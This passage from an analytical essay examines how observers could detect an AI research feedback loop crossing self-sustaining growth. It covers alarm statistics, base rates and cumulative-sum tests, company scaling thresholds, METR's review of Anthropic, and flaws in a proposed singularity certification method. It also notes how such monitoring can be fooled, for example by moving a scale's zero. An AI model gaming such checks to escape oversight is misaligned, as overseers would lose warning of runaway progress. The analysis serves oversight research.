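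Cotra's first step separates progress in algorithms from growth in training compute. Suppose algorithms and compute each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles from two units to four and compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three. Cotra estimates that algorithms have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total progress to double, and widens the range to 2 to 3 because AI may not be the only cause of the speedup. This step holds up well. In the example, if AI accounts for 80 per cent of the doubling, it speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 2.1, which is within her wider range.

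The second step converts the gain in algorithmic progress into a gain in labour. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments have equal weight, so the gain in labour is the square of the gain in algorithmic progress, or 4 to 9. If labour has a weight of only a third, the range is 8 to 27. If its weight is 0.78, as the interviews for *AI 2027* imply, the range is 2.4 to 4.1.

Cotra then accounts for new ideas becoming harder to find sooner, which raises the estimate to about ten. Suppose staff and chips both triple every year, which used to be just enough for steady progress, and algorithms have now improved at twice the old pace for six months. They are six months further along than they would have been, so new ideas take about 1.7 times as much effort. With equal weights on labour and chips, labour has to be (2 × 1.7)², or 12, times as productive. At three times the old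 pace, the same calculation gives 81, so ten is a reasonable guess but not a tight estimate.

In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra notes the agreement, but METR treats these polls as very loose evidence. If the true speed-up is much smaller, either AI caused less of the doubling than METR thinks, or labour matters more than Cotra assumes.

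The inference to compounding is the weakest step. If staff and chips keep tripling every year, keeping algorithmic progress at twice the old pace requires total research effort to grow ninefold a year instead of threefold. If labour and chips are weighted equally, AI's multiplier on labour must also grow ninefold a year to hold that pace. In a loop with R fixed at 0.5, researchers would therefore keep becoming more productive, but progress would never exceed twice the old pace.

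The acceleration would compound only if the multiplier grew faster than that. Anthropic's polls put the multiplier at about 4 in March and 12 in October, or 6.6-fold growth a year. Taken at face value, this is too slow even to maintain the doubled pace. But if labour has a weight of 0.78, 4.1-fold growth a year would be enough to maintain it, so the pace would keep rising at the polled rate. The polls are too crude to show which case holds, particularly because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

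### What the next year of data would look like

The table shows how many points Anthropic would gain on its index under different explanations. It assumes an old pace of 15 points a year, a current pace of 30, a generation time of six months, and outside inputs that keep growing as they did before. In the rows with feedback, each half-year's progress is R times the previous half-year's, plus 7.5 points from outside inputs.

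| Explanation | First half-year | Second half-year | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unusually large training run | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| A lasting gain from a new training method, without feedback | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Feedback with R steady at 0.5 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Feedback with R rising to 0.6 and then 0.7 | 16.5 | 19 | 36 |
| Feedback with R at 1.1 | 24 | 34 | 58 |

If the uncertainty is proportionally as large as in METR's main analysis, the interval would be roughly 24 to 44 points a year for a true pace of 30, and about 46 to 85 for a true pace of 58. A year of data would therefore probably be enough to distinguish between a return to the old pace, a steady doubled pace and a loop at 1.1. It would not be enough to distinguish 30 points a year from 36, and changes to the benchmarks in the index could obscure even the larger differences.

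The second and third rows are identical, so no capability curve can distinguish them. To tell them apart, an observer would have to find out what the laboratory could achieve without AI help. The fourth row shows that a rising pace doesn't prove the loop has crossed the threshold. If R climbed from 0.5 to 0.75 and stayed there, the pace would eventually double again with the loop still below the threshold.

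A rising pace would be much stronger evidence if the laboratory's staff and stock of chips had stopped growing. Progress would then slow in every row except the last, once the gains already on their way had arrived. Leading laboratories are unlikely to stop hiring and buying chips for the sake of a measurement, but a shortage of chips or money might force them to. Until then, observers have to estimate how much of each year's progress came from the growth in inputs, and the companies hold most of the figures needed for that estimate.

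## Setting an alarm: base rates, repeated looks and company thresholds

Even with a good estimate of R, someone has to decide how to respond to it. The test's error rates alone aren't enough to decide this, because the chance that a particular alarm is real also depends on the base rate, which is how likely a crossing was before anyone ran the test.

Suppose a loop has a 2 per cent chance of crossing R = 1 in a given quarter, and the test has 80 per cent power and a 5 per cent false alarm rate. In 1,000 quarters there would be 20 crossings, and the test would detect 16 of them. The other 980 quarters would produce 49 false alarms, so about one in four of the 65 alarms would be real. If the chance of a crossing were 20 per cent, there would be 160 real alarms and 40 false ones, so four in five would be real.

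Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

Odds after an alarm = odds before × (power / false alarm rate)

For this test the last factor is 80/5, or 16, so an alarm turns odds of 1 to 49 into 16 to 49. When the test raises no alarm, the factor is the miss rate divided by the true negative rate, or 20/95.

| Chance of a crossing before the test | After an alarm | After no alarm |
|---|---|---|
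| 2% | 25% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 80% | 5% |

Few real indicators are this good. An alarm from the best combined indicator for lakes, with 62 per cent power and 51 per cent false alarms, would raise a 20 per cent chance only to 23 per cent. A second alarm helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. Two such alarms from the good test would raise a 2 per cent chance to 84 per cent. But alarms from two capability indices that share benchmarks, or from a regression slope and an autocorrelation calculated from the same record, don't provide much more evidence than one alarm.

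### Why nobody knows the base rate

No laboratory has a confirmed crossing on record, so a base rate can't be calculated from past cases. Forecasts of related events give a rough range. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Jack Clark put the chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent. If the chance is the same in each remaining quarter, 60 per cent works out to about 8 per cent a quarter. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is about 9 to 21 per cent a quarter. Neither event is the same as crossing R = 1, which could happen before full automation or still not have happened after it.

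Lifland and colleagues now infer from METR's assessment that AI is speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts gave less than a 4 per cent chance of that happening by November 2026. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold this year. Both underestimated AI's effect on research, which is a reason to distrust low base rates but a weaker reason to believe high ones, because steady feedback with R at 0.41 is enough for a 1.7-fold speed-up.

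The loop may already be self-sustaining, since the most favourable inputs collected by Cunningham and colleagues put R at 1.26. An observer can't remove this uncertainty, but can report what an alarm would mean at several base rates instead of assuming one without stating it.

### Looking again and again

A 5 per cent false alarm rate applies to a single test. An observer who ran an independent test every week would raise at least one false alarm in 93 per cent of quiet years (1 − 0.95^52). Real weekly tests share most of their data, so the figure would be lower, but watching several laboratories raises it again. Independent quarterly tests of five laboratories would produce at least one false alarm in 64 per cent of quiet years.

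A stricter test would raise fewer false alarms but also detect fewer real cases. To keep the yearly false alarm rate at 5 per cent, each weekly test would need a false alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent. A test that had 80 per cent power at the old level would then have 27 per cent power.

A cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, uses the data better because it lets small deviations add up. Each month the observer measures, in standard errors, how far the laboratory's progress exceeded what was expected. The observer subtracts an allowance of, say, 0.5 and adds the result to a running total, which resets to zero whenever it turns negative. If the monthly readings are 1.2, 0.3, 1.6 and 1.4, the totals are 0.7, 0.5, 1.6 and 2.5. With the alarm level at 2.4, the alarm sounds in the fourth month, although none of the four readings would have been significant at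 the 5 per cent level on its own.

The observer chooses the alarm level to set the average time between false alarms. A longer average time between false alarms also means a longer detection delay. The table gives average detection delays from a standard approximation by the statistician David Siegmund, with the allowance set to half the shift.

| Average time between false alarms | Delay if progress shifts by 1 standard error | Delay if it shifts by half a standard error |
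|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.7 months | 4.9 months |
| 5 years | 5.1 months | 11.8 months |
| 20 years | 7.7 months | 20.6 months |

For Anthropic, METR's uncertainty implies a standard error of roughly 5 index points on a year's progress, or 1.4 points on a month's if monthly errors are independent. In the earlier forecast of Anthropic's next year, a loop at R = 1.1 gained 24 points in the first half-year and a loop at 0.5 gained 15. The difference is 1.5 points a month, about one standard error, so the middle column applies. A rise from 0.5 to 0.6 would add only a quarter of a point a month at first, so the chart would take longer to detect it than the last column shows.

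If a generation takes six months, a delay of five months is shorter than one generation, and little would happen in that time at R = 1.1. But if the only useful reading is the score of each new model, the delay is about five generations, however short the generations become. In five generations a lead grows 1.6-fold at R = 1.1 and 7.6-fold at R = 1.5, although the loop at R = 1.5 would also shift the readings more and set off the alarm sooner.

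A laboratory that logs ancestry could use the sequential test that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The observer updates the odds after each new piece of data and stops when they pass a fixed upper or lower limit, so the error rates hold however often anyone looks. To distinguish R = 0.9 from R = 1.1 with Poisson offspring, the observer raises the alarm once offspring outnumber parents by about 14, and concludes that the loop is subcritical once parents outnumber offspring by about 8. This takes about 92 parents on average if R is 1.1 and 69 if it is 0.9, compared with 150 for a test of fixed size. The observer still has to wait until each parent has had time to produce its offspring.

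Neither method identifies the cause of a change. A cumulative-sum chart of Anthropic's capability scores would react to a new training method just as it would to feedback.

### Weighing the two errors

Let F be the cost of a pause that turns out to be unnecessary, and M the harm from a missed crossing that a pause would have prevented. If p is the chance that the loop has crossed, pausing is better on average when:

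p > F/(F + M)

If a missed crossing is nine times as costly as an unneeded pause, the observer should act once p passes 10 per cent. Combining this with Bayes' rule gives the alarm level itself. The observer should raise the alarm when the evidence is more likely under a crossing than under no crossing by a factor of at least:

(odds against a crossing before the test) × F/M

If M is ten times F, the factor is 49/10, or 4.9, with a 2 per cent base rate and 0.4 with a 20 per cent base rate. At 0.4, even evidence that points mildly against a crossing would justify a pause.

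The test affects the decision to pause only if the ratio of M to F is within a certain range. With the test and the 2 per cent base rate from the start of this section, that range is from 3 to about 230. Below it, a pause is not justified even after an alarm, and above it, a pause is justified even without one. At a 20 per cent base rate, the range is from a quarter to 19. Someone who thinks a missed crossing could end in human extinction will probably put the ratio above both ranges, and someone who expects a supercritical spell to fizzle out will put it below the first, so better statistics would not settle their disagreement.

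One reason to act on weak evidence is that proof could come late. A loop just above the threshold could take years to detect, and a fast one could go through several generations before an observer has proof. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they expect systems in 2027 that a company would prefer to its entire human research staff. They don't think companies are on track to align such systems, and they think China could probably steal the training recipe. Anthropic itself has written that effectively slowing the technology would "likely be a good thing", as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

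The strongest argument against a pause by one company is that M may be small even when a crossing is certain, because the pause prevents little of the harm if rivals continue. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's share-offering document as saying that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to close the loop. On that reading, Anthropic would count F as very large. False alarms can also make people less likely to heed later ones. The evidence may not be good enough yet, either. Davidson, who became more inclined to expect accelerating progress after METR's assessment, thinks it "could still go either way".

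Based on the formula, a company could partly solve this problem by using low-cost responses when the evidence is weak. Extra logging or an outside audit costs far less than a pause, so F is small and a low p is enough to justify either one. A pause can wait for a higher p, provided the company has agreed on that level in advance.

### What the companies measure

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. The other large laboratories have comparable documents. The table uses the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, as Cotra describes it, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

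| Threshold | What has to happen | Period | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The company observes or expects progress at twice its fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI | No fixed length | The company |
| OpenAI, "High" | Models help as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Compared with 2024 | Leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
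| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent exists, or a new generation of model takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Several months, for the speed-up | Leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made progress substantially faster than historical rates | None stated | Internal governance bodies |
| Google DeepMind, automation | A model can do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost | None stated | Internal governance bodies |

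None of these thresholds corresponds to R = 1. Steady feedback doubles the pace at R = 0.5, so a subcritical loop could meet Anthropic's threshold. At R = 0.8, it could produce the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's "Critical" threshold. Conversely, a laboratory that ran short of money and chips might have R = 1.1 and still progress more slowly than it used to.

Anthropic treats the doubling as a possible early warning rather than the danger itself. The company's explanation, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, is that it may precede a regime in which automation compounds and effective scale grows between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold in a year. By the growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, training compute and algorithmic efficiency together used to multiply effective scale by about 12 to 15 a year. On a log scale, a thousandfold increase is only 2.6 to 2.8 times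 that pace, which is within METR's interval for Anthropic's current pace. A ten-billionfold increase is about nine times the old pace, so a doubling gives a lot of warning of the upper end of the range but very little of the lower end.

The prescribed responses also differ. OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development at the "Critical" level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Mowshowitz lists what Anthropic plans to complete by the time it reaches its own threshold: ambitious security research, central logs of all critical AI development with AI systems checking them, systematic alignment assessments, and stronger internal attempts to break its safeguards. A false alarm would make Anthropic do this work earlier than necessary. That is much less disruptive than a pause, which justifies a lower alarm level.

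### Anthropic's threshold in 2026

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative one and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR relied instead on its own tests of the model and on the lack of any public sign that the model had automated a field. It recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators.

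Anthropic had revised its threshold by August, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists the revision among the changes to its policy. The public version of the report put the speed-up from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2", though SiliconANGLE quoted the company as "less confident in this assessment" than before. The private version, which METR read, was closer to the threshold, with a central estimate just below 2, according to Brinsa. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

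In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The review was published on 5 November, nearly four months after the date the report covered. That lag is about as long as the delay of a cumulative-sum chart and adds to it.

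Earlier that week, Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's assessment alongside the policy, Cotra concluded on 6 November that the company had already crossed the threshold. The policy also counts progress that Anthropic expects but has not yet made, so the company could meet the threshold before its current models showed a doubling.

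A reading of 1.97 was not meaningfully different from the threshold of 2. If the indicator was as uncertain as METR's main estimate of the pace, there was about a 46 per cent chance that the true factor was above 2. An alarm that goes off whenever the estimate passes 2 would do so about 4 per cent of the time at a true factor of 1.5, half the time at 2 and 92 per cent of the time at 2.5. These rates are reasonable for an early warning, but they do not account for the choice of index and models, which matters more. A company could avoid a sharp cutoff by publishing the probability that it has crossed the threshold instead of a yes or no.

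A company's choice of indicator also affects whether an alarm goes off, because one measure could move a long way while another barely changes. Anthropic's August report covered an unreleased model that was only 1.5 points ahead on the company's capability index, about a month of progress. But the same model scored 62.8 per cent on CoBench, compared with 50.3 for Mythos 5. CoBench tests whether a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's researchers had already solved, and Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85. Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates the capability of the unreleased model, which may be specialised for internal work.

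Including a company's expectations in the threshold triggers the alarm earlier, and a company that can anticipate its next model's capabilities should not have to wait for the scores. But outsiders can't check an expectation against data, especially when the company has redacted most of the evidence. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details. A dated forecast, such as a range for the capability index six months ahead, would let outsiders assess the company's judgement later.

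Mowshowitz no longer takes such thresholds literally. He expects a laboratory to change its threshold if a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless, and to act even if no threshold has been formally crossed when a model is obviously dangerous. He would rather companies honour their thresholds even when they think a crossing shouldn't count, because people under pressure to release a model will find reasons why it doesn't. There is also a statistical reason to keep thresholds fixed, since the false alarm rate is undefined if an observer can move the alarm level after seeing the data.

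### Certifying that a loop is safe

A silent alarm is weak evidence of safety, though the second column of results in the first table shows this only for a test with high power. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proposes a more ambitious approach, in which operators would use records of power, bandwidth, data and benchmark scores to certify that runaway growth cannot happen. They would escalate when the margin shrinks and shut the system down if it crosses a threshold.

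Their central test resembles the elasticity condition. If capability is I and its rate of improvement is at least a × I^p, where a is a positive constant and p is above 1, capability becomes infinite by a date they can calculate. If p is at most 1 and the multiplier stays bounded, capability cannot become infinite in finite time. They would estimate p, the elasticity of the rate of improvement with respect to capability, from rolling slopes of the logged series.

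The estimate depends on where the capability scale has its zero. If a model's score rises from 100 to 105 while the pace of improvement rises by a tenth, p is ln 1.1/ln 1.05, or 1.95, and the operator should escalate. Subtracting 80 from every score turns the same progress into a rise from 20 to 25. This lowers p to 0.43, and the operator can certify the system as safe. Jafari and colleagues hold that adding a constant leaves their qualitative results unchanged. This is true of whether capability eventually becomes infinite, but not of a slope measured over a limited range. They fix the zero at a reference date so that everyone gets the same answer, but a different date would give a different answer.

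Noise is also a serious problem, because the method compares rates of change. If an observer measures the pace of progress in two successive years, each with a standard error of 17 per cent (roughly the precision of METR's estimate), and the index rises from 150 to 180 between them, the standard error of p is about 1.3. To certify safety with a 5 per cent error rate, the estimate of p would have to be below about −1.1, so only a laboratory whose progress was slowing sharply could pass. The paper's highlights describe the tests as robust to noise, but its abstract leaves random variation to future work.

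Physical limits give a firmer basis for ruling out infinite capability, because a data centre with a fixed power supply can do only a finite amount of computing. But they don't rule out a rapid rise to a high ceiling. Every scenario in Burtsev's simulations has a ceiling and so is consistent with this limit, including the one that goes from today's capability to four-fifths of the maximum in five years. Algorithms can also keep improving on the same chips under a power cap, which is the loop that R describes.

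The proposal is more useful as a plan for responding than as a certificate. An operator can impose power limits and evaluation gates, and deciding beforehand which reading triggers which measure would reduce the temptation to reinterpret an alarm once it sounds. The readings would have to come from a better test than the slope of a benchmark curve, and be visible to someone other than the operator.
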